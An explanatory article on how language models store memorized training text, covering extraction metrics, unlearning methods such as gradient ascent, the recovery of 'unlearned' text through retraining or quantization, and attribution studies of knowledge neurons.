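# How language models store memorized text, and what unlearning needs to know about it

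## Memorization, storage and unlearning: the basic terms

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, and it can repeat some of that text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, its 800-gigabyte training collection. This raises copyright and privacy problems. The sure remedy is to train the model again without the text in question, which is expensive. Unlearning is the attempt to get the same result by changing the trained model. It is an open question whether anyone can do that precisely without first knowing which weights hold the text.

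### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words). Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If $p$ is a prompt and $s$ a continuation made up of the tokens $s_1,\dots,s_k$, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the single steps:

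$$P(s\mid p)=P(s_1\mid p)\cdot P(s_2\mid p,s_1)\cdots P(s_k\mid p,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The procedure doesn't distinguish between learning English and learning one particular page of English, since both make the next token easier to predict.

For each token position the network keeps a running state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, and the next layer does the same with the updated vector. Two kinds of component do the computing. An attention head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and brings a weighted mix of their information into the current state. The feed-forward block (often "MLP") works on one position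 at a time. It is a small two-layer network whose intermediate units are the feed-forward neurons, and in its simplest form it adds

$$\mathrm{FF}(h)=\sum_n \sigma(k_n\cdot h)\,v_n$$

to the state $h$. Neuron $n$ has input weights $k_n$ and output weights $v_n$. When $h$ resembles $k_n$, the activation function $\sigma$ gives a large value and the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_n$. Hence a popular reading of the block as a key-value memory, in which $k_n$ is the pattern to recognize and $v_n$ is what to add on recognizing it. After the last layer the model converts the state into next-token probabilities.

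On this reading, the feed-forward neurons are the obvious place to look for stored text, but attention still matters because a component can be necessary for retrieving a text without storing any of it. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small transformers on random strings of 100 binary digits. When they held the attention weights of one-layer models at zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the strings because the feed-forward block had no information about which string to continue.

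### Three things called memorization

Researchers use "memorization" to mean at least three different things. The first is recalling a fact, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and does so for other wordings of the question too. The second is fitting a wrong label. If someone has labeled one photograph of a cat as a dog, an image classifier can learn to answer "dog" for that photograph alone, even though the pattern in the other photographs points to "cat". The third is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a long training passage exactly when given its beginning.

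In experiments, models can recall facts without having a fixed text to repeat. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted templated biographies in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the models were trained only on varied paraphrases of each biography, yet they could still supply the personal details. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases even did better than its counterpart trained on exact copies when prompted with only the person's name. Findings about where a model stores a fact therefore can't be applied to where it stores a paragraph without further argument.

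The usual test for verbatim memorization comes from Carlini and colleagues. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain a $k$-token prefix $p$ immediately followed by $s$, and the model outputs $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The standard test uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and every token of the continuation must match. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in Carlini and colleagues' data. Many studies of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, use 32 tokens for both the prefix and the continuation.

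Suppose, slightly extending their example, that the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the prompt is the first four words, and the model's vocabulary splits the number into the tokens "555", "-", "67" and "89". If the model outputs those four tokens in that order, the string is extractable. If it outputs "555", "-", "67", "98", three of the four positions match. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) records this share as a score, here 0.75, but the same output fails the exact test.

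Greedy decoding also doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to the text. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding returns all fifty tokens correctly, but random sampling produces the whole passage with probability $0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$, or about once in 200 tries.

The exact-match test misses some stored text. In the Hubble models, planted Wikipedia passages with 4 copies already had measurably higher probability than passages the model had not been trained on, but the test showed no difference until there were 16 copies. Its results also sometimes fail to reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the result for 10 to 20% of the sequences they drew from a published list of memorized Pythia text. Only a small fraction of tokens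 differed, which they suspect was due to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

False positives are probably more serious for unlearning than false negatives. Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving their test passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. It completed about 6%, while a similar-sized model trained on the Pile completed 40%. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, find a much larger share of false positives. They divide $P(s\mid p)$ by the average probability of $s$ after thousands of randomly chosen training prefixes. A high ratio means that $s is much more likely after $p$ than after other prefixes. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that meet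 the ordinary criterion fail theirs, and the highest figure is for four-token names such as "United States of America". These figures are rough because they depend on a cut-off calibrated separately for each model. But the paper's practical point still holds, that there is no particular stored copy to remove if a continuation is common throughout the language.

### Recitation, reconstruction, recollection

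*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides extractable text into three categories by the likely reason a model can reproduce it. Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training data, typically software licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. Reconstruction covers text that follows a template, which the paper's working definition limits to a short repeated string or a series of rising numbers. A model that has learned to count can complete such a series even if it never occurred in training. Recollection covers the remaining text, which has no evident pattern and which the model reproduces after few exposures.

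Recitation accounts for most memorized sequences in Pythia models of every size, but recollection grows fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Surprisingly, many of the recollected examples are legal or liturgical texts, which one would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned slight variants of wording or numbering.

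The three labels probably do not correspond to three mechanisms. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained small pattern-recognition networks to identify each passage's class from the model's attention weights alone. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and reaches 100% for perfect sorting. With the original classes, the lowest score was 64.7%, for recollection. When they instead divided memorized text into passages the model can largely guess from the prompt and passages it has to recall, the lowest score rose to 89.0%. They conclude that models may only appear to memorize text after a few exposures, because of near-duplicates and unnoticed templates.

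Eichin and colleagues did find a difference between recited and recollected text, but in training, not retrieval. Updates from other training data kept working against the model's memorization of recited passages, which seem to need their duplicates to stay memorized, and had little effect on recollected ones. Both results can be right, because attention weights are evidence about how the model retrieves a text, while the training measurements concern how it learns and retains one. The attention weights also leave out the feed-forward blocks, and the training measurements rest on 32 passages per class. It is safest to use "recited" and "recollected" as descriptions of the training data.

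### Repetition, size and prompt length

The standard measurements of what makes text extractable come from Carlini and colleagues (2022), who tested GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They found three log-linear trends, meaning that multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds about the same amount to the effect. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages the model could complete. The share also rose steadily as the number of repetitions in the training data increased from 2 to 900. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450, so text can be present in the weights but not extractable until the prompt includes enough of its beginning. The researchers deliberately over-represented repeated text in their sample, so the trends are much more informative than the absolute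 percentages.

Even in 2022, the trends did not fully hold in other model families. In T5, a family of models trained to fill in gaps, passages with about 140 copies were more extractable than those with somewhat more, apparently because many of the passages with about 140 copies consisted of blank space. The OPT models showed similar trends but memorized far less. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and the experiment could not separate these two possible explanations.

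Newer work has better controls. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned passages to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that often-repeated passages would not also be easier to memorize. Memorization rose with the number of copies and fell when the same copies were spread through five times as much other text. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. Chen and colleagues confirm that memorization rises nearly log-linearly with model size within six model families, up to 32 billion parameters, and that it differs by up to a hundredfold between families. Nguyen and colleagues found that capacity grew in proportion to the parameter count even for random digits, where better command of language cannot help. That capacity was roughly half a bit to one bit per parameter. Tiwari and colleagues again found more memorized passages with longer prompts. *Memorization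 Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports much better recall when the prompt starts at the opening of a repeated excerpt than when it starts at a random place inside it.

### Why a model might have to memorize

One might hope that memorization is a mere defect of training, which a better method would avoid at no cost. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to think otherwise, at least for classification. He measures the memorization of a label by comparing models trained with and without the example:

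$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ the dataset, $S^{\setminus i}$ the dataset without example $i$, and $h$ the resulting model. If the model gives the recorded label 95% of the time after training with the example and 10% of the time after training without it, the value is 0.85. Counterfactual memorization applies the same comparison to text, using accuracy on a passage instead of the label. It takes a lot of compute because it requires additional training runs.

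In this argument, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (species, angles, lighting), with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. A dataset of $n$ examples will therefore contain many subpopulations with exactly one member. Some of these single examples are true outliers, and memorizing them gains nothing because similar examples will hardly ever appear again. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency around $1/n$, which will appear again, and the algorithm has only that one example to learn from. It cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so to do well on the second kind it has to fit the first too, including some mislabelled examples, provided the recorded label is still the best available guess.

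Feldman turns this into a bound. An algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of single examples it gets wrong, where $\tau_1$ depends only on $n$ and how the frequencies are distributed. For 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has frequency proportional to $1/i$), $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the samples occur once, and an algorithm that does not fit them has an error roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

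*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites confirmations of the theory in image classification and language tasks, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. Extending the theory from labels to passages is a larger step, because the theorem concerns a single answer that the rest of the data does not determine, and a model could need many such answers without needing any paragraph word for word. The theory's warning about side effects does carry over, in that removing a rare example may lower accuracy on cases that resemble it. A model that had never trained on the example would have the same weakness.

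### Unlearning and its two simplest formulas

That never-trained model is the yardstick. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes the goal of unlearning as a model equivalent to, or at least behaving like, one retrained on the same data minus the information to be removed. Write $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the forget set (the examples to remove), $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Then the aim is

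$$U\big(A(D),D_f\big)\approx A(D\setminus D_f).$$

The retain set $D_r$ holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In practice it is usually a sample of the remaining data. If the standard is a retrained model, the right probability for a forgotten passage is seldom zero. A retrained model would still complete a well-known licence text if enough near-copies remained in its data, so unlearning has removed too much if the unlearned model cannot do the same.

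Exact unlearning meets the standard by construction. One scheme, SISA, splits the data into $N$ parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only one model. Large language models are not well suited to this splitting, and most methods for them are what Liu calls empirical, meaning that they train the finished model for some further steps and offer no guarantee.

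The steps use the ordinary training loss. For a set of texts $S$ and weights $\theta$,

$$L(\theta;S)=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves against the gradient. Gradient ascent moves along it, on the forget set, with a step size $\eta$:

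$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)$$

Each step makes the forget texts less probable, and nothing in the formula marks the point at which to stop. A token with probability 0.9 contributes a loss of about 0.1, one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, and the loss has no ceiling. Long before the numbers get extreme, the weights that also serve ordinary language may have moved a good way. Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

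$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)-\eta\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_r)$$

The forget term raises the loss on $D_f$, the retain term lowers it on $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The retain term protects what the model should keep only to the extent that $D_r$ represents it.

A 2023 competition that Liu describes shows how far plain gradient ascent falls short. It used face images and a small network so that the organizers could retrain models for comparison. On a score of similarity to those retrained models, retraining itself reached about 0.19, the winning entry 0.12 and gradient ascent 0.06. The winners often combined fine-tuning on the retain set with adding noise or resetting some weights.

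### Finding the weights

Both formulas change every weight with a non-zero gradient, whether or not it holds the forget text. A higher loss on that text doesn't show whether the procedure has erased the information or only suppressed its output. Localization is the search for the weights, neurons, heads or layers that hold or retrieve a given piece of training material, and there are three main ways to do it.

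Attribution scores each component by how strongly the output depends on it, usually using gradients or a refinement of them such as integrated gradients. Eichin and colleagues, for example, split every change in a passage's loss during training into contributions from individual layers.

Ablation means switching off a neuron or attention head, by setting its output to zero or some neutral value, and checking whether the model can still produce the passage. Chen and colleagues replace one attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and count how many tokens of the memorized sequence change.

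Activation patching means inserting an internal state from one run or model into another and checking whether the output changes to match. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with weights. They trained a model on one set of strings and then on a second, during which it forgot the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance.

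## The argument that precise unlearning depends on knowing how text is stored

If we knew which weights hold a passage, it seems we could change only those weights, which neither gradient ascent nor gradient difference does. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) treat this knowledge as a precondition in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They say effective unlearning relies on identifying the target knowledge accurately, removing it beyond recovery and checking what else the removal affected. For memorized text, the argument rests on four claims and fails if any of them is false.

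1. Memorized material has identifiable storage. Some limited set of weights holds the passage and the other weights don't. The claim fails if training spreads the passage over weights that also serve ordinary English. Studies that control or follow training test it best, because they can record what changes as the model learns the text.
2. Existing methods can find that storage. A passage could have a definite place that attribution and ablation both miss. Nobody has an answer key for an ordinary model, so the cleanest tests use models in which researchers chose the storage site themselves.
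3. Changing the weights at that site erases the material. The alternative is that the change only blocks the text's way to the output. Recovery tests bear on this: researchers unlearn a text, disturb the model and see whether the text returns.
4. The rest of the model survives. Unlearning trials test this by measuring performance on the retain set and on general benchmarks.

Even if all four claims hold, they show only that locating a text is one way to unlearn it precisely. The stronger thesis, that precise unlearning requires knowing how text is stored, is true only if no other method works. Retraining from scratch works without that knowledge, so the thesis can only apply to methods that modify a trained model.

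### Suppression and erasure

Take the key-value picture of a feed-forward block and shrink it to two neurons with a shared output gate $g$, a single number that multiplies whatever the neurons produce:

$$\mathrm{out}(h)=g\,\big[\sigma(k_1\cdot h)\,v_1+\sigma(k_2\cdot h)\,v_2\big]$$

Let $\sigma$ leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Suppose the prompt for one phone number produces the state $h=(1,0)$ and the prompt for another produces $h=(0,1)$. The keys are $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$, so each prompt activates one neuron with strength 1. The values are scores for two possible next tokens, "67" and "98". With $v_1=(2,-2)$, the first neuron raises the score for "67" and lowers the score for "98". With $v_2=(-2,2)$, the second neuron does the opposite. If $g=1$, the first prompt gives "67" a probability of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{-2})\approx 0.98$, and the second prompt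 gives "98" the same probability.

Setting $g=0$ makes the scores for both prompts zero, so each token has probability 0.5 and the outputs show no trace of either number. The values $v_1$ and $v_2$ haven't changed. If someone then trains the model further on the first number only, the gradients for the keys and values are zero, because the closed gate multiplies them, so training can change only the gate. The loss falls at a rate of 2 as the gate opens, and one step of size 0.25 raises $g$ to 0.5. The probability of "67" after the first prompt is then 0.88, and so is the probability of "98" after the second, although the further training never included the second number.

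Closing the gate suppressed the output but left the stored information in place. Setting $v_2=(0,0)$ would erase that information. No position of the gate would then favour "98" over "67", and only information about the second number itself could restore what was erased.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal version. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could practically guess, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the answer if and only if

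$$I\big(U(\theta),Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The closed gate fails this standard, since anyone who reads $v_2$ can tell which way the second number ended.

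They also built something close to the gate example in a real language model. First they trained it on invented birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they held the first half fixed and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, slightly above 31.2%, the highest accuracy that a model with no training on the birthdays reached in a control test. The first half of the layers still held the information, although the outputs alone suggested that the unlearning had succeeded. When they retrained the model on some of the forgotten birthdays, accuracy quickly returned to 83%.

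### Material that comes back

That was an artificial case, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the result applies to natural ones. Their main experiments used facts that the model, usually an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, unlearned them all, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for the forget material away from their usual values. With every method, accuracy on the fifth left out of retraining returned to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

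The result was different for randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, less than 35% of the accuracy came back, so these methods may have erased most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Although they tested only one dataset of this kind, the result is a reason to expect that experiments will overstate how well unlearning works when researchers fine-tune a text into a model and then try to remove it.

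Verbatim text has nevertheless come back in such experiments. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until it had memorized the text, then applied gradient ascent to the excerpt. Next they trained the model on general facts about the main characters that included none of the excerpt. Its completions of 15 passages moved much closer to the original again, and some reproduced it verbatim. In another test, they unlearned hazardous technical knowledge in a different 7-billion-parameter model, and a second language model graded the quality of its answers from 1 to 10. The average fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after gradient ascent, then rose to 5.2 after further training on public background material that didn't contain the answers. This unlearning had changed only a small set of added weights,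 which makes recovery easier, but gradient ascent on all the weights was no more durable.

Further training brings the text back only in some cases. Hu and colleagues tested this with lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. Training on English text that ended in "Anthony", without "Mark", restored it in 100% of trials. Other English names restored it in 20% and gibberish in 9%. Recovery also depended on how often the pair had occurred in the original lists, and could reach 100% with seven occurrences but stayed at zero with one. Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token but leaves the association between tokens in place, so restoring one restores the other.

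Researchers disagree about what counts as related text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the recovery to shared sentence structure and only a limited part to shared topic. That would fit a gate that controls a type of sentence better than one that controls a topic.

Compression needs no further training at all. Developers often quantize a model, meaning that they store each weight with fewer bits so that it takes less memory. In its simplest form quantization rounds a weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

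$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}(w/\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5. With 4 bits both round to 0, and the change is gone. With 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, and it survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found this pattern in practice. Methods with a retain term left 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression, while 8-bit compression made little difference. The averages hide a lot of variation. These are their scores for the overlap between the model's continuations and the true text of the Harry Potter novels, where lower means less memorized text:

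| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent alone looks perfect here, but it made the model useless, with a score of zero on questions about the retain set. Gradient difference held up fairly well on the novels, ending close to the model that had never trained on them. On news articles, it ended roughly midway between a model that had never trained on the articles and the original model. The serious failure is in the fourth row, where most of the text returned.

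Zhang and colleagues blame efforts to protect the rest of the model. Unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, about a thirtieth of the peak rate in the original training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the retain term further limits changes to the weights. Erasing the text therefore conflicts with preserving the rest of the model. They propose a higher learning rate, applied only to the attention and feed-forward modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. This reduced the 75.6 in the table to 16.4. By their reasoning, the larger steps erase the text, and the rough localization limits the side effects. It didn't always limit them. For gradient difference, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

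But small changes can't be the whole explanation. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining recovered the facts even after RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, and it often did so after unlearning with no retain term. Evidently, a method can move the weights far enough to pass the compression test and still leave information that retraining can recover. Failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were erased either, because if each fact had a separate gate, training on some facts would not open the gates of the others.

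### Could outputs be enough?

The researchers got all of these results by disturbing a model and reading its outputs, without having to know where it stored anything. This is the best argument for judging unlearning by outputs alone. If ordinary prompts are too weak a test, developers can use harder ones, including prompts that vary the original wording, and adjust the method until it passes. For example, in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, breaking up the uniform sentence structure of the forget set reduced relearning, sped up forgetting and made it conflict less with general performance, all without a search for the storage site.

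What people want from unlearning also matters. A novelist whose work a chatbot recites may object only to the recitation, which a filter could remedy. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that prompt instructions and filters could match fine-tuning on unlearning tests. They don't present these as a universal solution, and the result may equally mean that the tests were too easy. But a user who can only send prompts to a company's model can't retrain or compress it. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach.

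The case is much weaker once other people have the weights or can fine-tune the model through a paid service. A filter outside the model doesn't come with a downloaded copy. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that even methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to a set of test questions reveal what knowledge remains. *Position* (2026) objects that the influence of training examples can persist in skills and habits that extend well beyond those examples, so outputs can't show whether it is gone.

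There is direct evidence from inside image classifiers. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked for internal features specific to the classes that 12 unlearning methods had supposedly removed, then strengthened those features while the network ran. For most methods, the network recognized the classes again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in language models too: the last stage of a model can become insensitive to a concept however much the earlier layers still encode about it.

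Internal traces need a fair baseline, though, because a classifier that never saw cats might still have features that separate cats from cars, learned from other animals. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore extends the retraining standard to internal states, comparing those of the unlearned model with those of a population of retrained models.

Knowledge of a model's internal states can also improve unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that standard unlearning mostly alters the dominant directions in these states, and that further training easily reverses those changes. A method that targeted the minor directions allowed significantly less recovery. This counts against relying on outputs alone, but it only partly supports the argument about storage, because the method depends on the geometry of internal states and not on where a given passage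 is stored.

### Doubts about targeting and about removal itself

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that a specific training example can't be cleanly identified, targeted and deleted in a model's parameters, as a row can be in a database, because nobody can directly interpret the parameters. They use "removal" to mean taking the example out of the dataset and training a new model. They call everything short of that "suppression", with the partial exception of a few methods that come with proofs and mostly don't suit generative models. A law that required the removal of training data might not accept suppression as compliance.

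If they are right, trying to find the weights that store a passage is a mistake. But they argue this because parameters are hard to read, and that difficulty reflects current methods as much as the models themselves. Localization experiments can test whether such weights can be found, and the answer may differ between a rare paragraph and a concept that appears in thousands of documents.

Their second point, which would hold even with a perfect map of storage, is that removing data doesn't guarantee the outputs people want. A model that has learned how phone numbers look may generate a particular number even if the training data no longer contains it. An image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse can still generate the character, because he appears in the background of personal photographs. Deciding what to remove is also hard. Deleting every official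 picture of Spiderman leaves pictures of people in Spiderman costumes, but deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than anyone intended.

For a long passage of text the problem is milder. A model may guess a phone number from general knowledge of English, but it is very unlikely to produce fifty arbitrary tokens in the right order that way. The main danger is that the forget set misses some copies, such as quotations and near-duplicates. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) draws a useful distinction between "untraining", which removes the influence of the given examples, and "unlearning", which removes the whole behaviour or concept that the examples illustrate. Removing one paragraph is close to untraining, while removing Spiderman is unlearning in this narrower sense. Most of the difficulties about scope that Bogen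 and colleagues describe apply to unlearning in this sense.

Dangerous capabilities are even harder to remove. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a harmful capability by combining pieces of knowledge that are individually harmless, for instance by using basic programming concepts to build a security exploit. The capability could therefore return even if all four claims were true of every document in the forget set, because nobody would want to delete knowledge that is useful elsewhere. This argument is based on how capabilities arise rather than on measurements of how often models rebuild them. It is weak for verbatim text, where the goal is to remove the exact wording, and Barez and colleagues regard removing specific, identifiable data for privacy and legal reasons as the most viable use of unlearning.

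Even there, they warn, deletion requests arrive one after another. Each new round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded, so a performance loss that looks acceptable after one round can become serious after many.

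## Attribution studies: facts traced to single neurons

The best-known attempts to trace training material to particular neurons study facts, because a fact such as the capital of Ireland can be tested with a one-word answer whose probability is easy to measure. These studies start from the interpretation of the feed-forward block as a key-value memory.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that the feed-forward sum $\sum_n \sigma(k_n\cdot h)\,v_n$ is almost identical to the formula for a neural memory, a network component that compares an input with a set of keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. Unlike the weights in a neural memory, the feed-forward weights $\sigma(k_n\cdot h)$ don't have to add up to 1, so hundreds of neurons can be strongly active at once.

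The formula alone doesn't show what the memories contain, so Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and, for each of these 160 neurons, found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Topics were more common in higher layers. One neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows, even when the sentences had no obvious wording in common.

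For the values, the researchers multiplied each output vector $v$ by the matrix $E$ that the model uses to turn its last state into token scores:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(v\,E)$$

This gives the next-token probabilities that the neuron would produce on its own. The study compared the top token with the one that followed in the neuron's strongest training example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, against 0.0004% for a random guess. So a few upper-layer neurons look like a stored prompt and its continuation, but the great majority don't.

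A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a word like "the" or "of", or the prompt was very short. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. This is discouraging for unlearning, since a neuron that activates on text about television shows presumably contributes to thousands of passages.

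### Scoring neurons for one fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that a handful of neurons express a given fact. They used BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 feed-forward neurons. They represented each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and tested the model with a sentence missing the last item, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

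The score for a neuron uses integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path instead of taking a single one. Let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when the neuron's activation at the blank has the value $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its actual activation. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}.$$

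The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, measures at each step how sharply the answer's probability changes with the activation, and averages the measurements.

Suppose BERT is choosing between "Dublin" and "Cork", and three neurons with activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ matter. The probability of "Dublin" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $z=4a+0.5b+1.5c-4$. For this prompt all three activations are 1, so $z=2$ and the probability is 0.88. The gradient for $a$ is only 0.42 there, because the probability is already close to 1. The gradients at four steps, $a=0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$, are 0.79, 1.00, 0.79 and 0.42, which average 0.75. With twenty steps the average is 0.76. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for $b$ and 0.26 for $c$.

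Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. In the example the cut-off is 0.15, so $b$ is dropped. The remaining neurons may include some that respond to the wording and have nothing to do with Ireland, so the researchers repeat the procedure for several paraphrases and keep only the neurons that pass in most of them. If $a$ passes in nine of ten paraphrases and $c$ in four, only $a$ counts as a knowledge neuron. They start with a required share of 70% and adjust it in steps of 5 percentage points, separately for each relation (capital, birthplace and so on), until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5.

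They applied this to 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with between eight and nine phrasings per relation on average. As a baseline they ran the same pipeline with the raw activation as the score:

| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
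| Change in the correct answer's probability after setting the neurons to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activation | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Most of the neurons were in the top layers. The low overlap between relations is the most impressive figure in the table, since it suggests that the method doesn't return the same highly active neurons every time. The first row is much less informative than it looks, because the procedure adjusts its filter until each fact has about four neurons.

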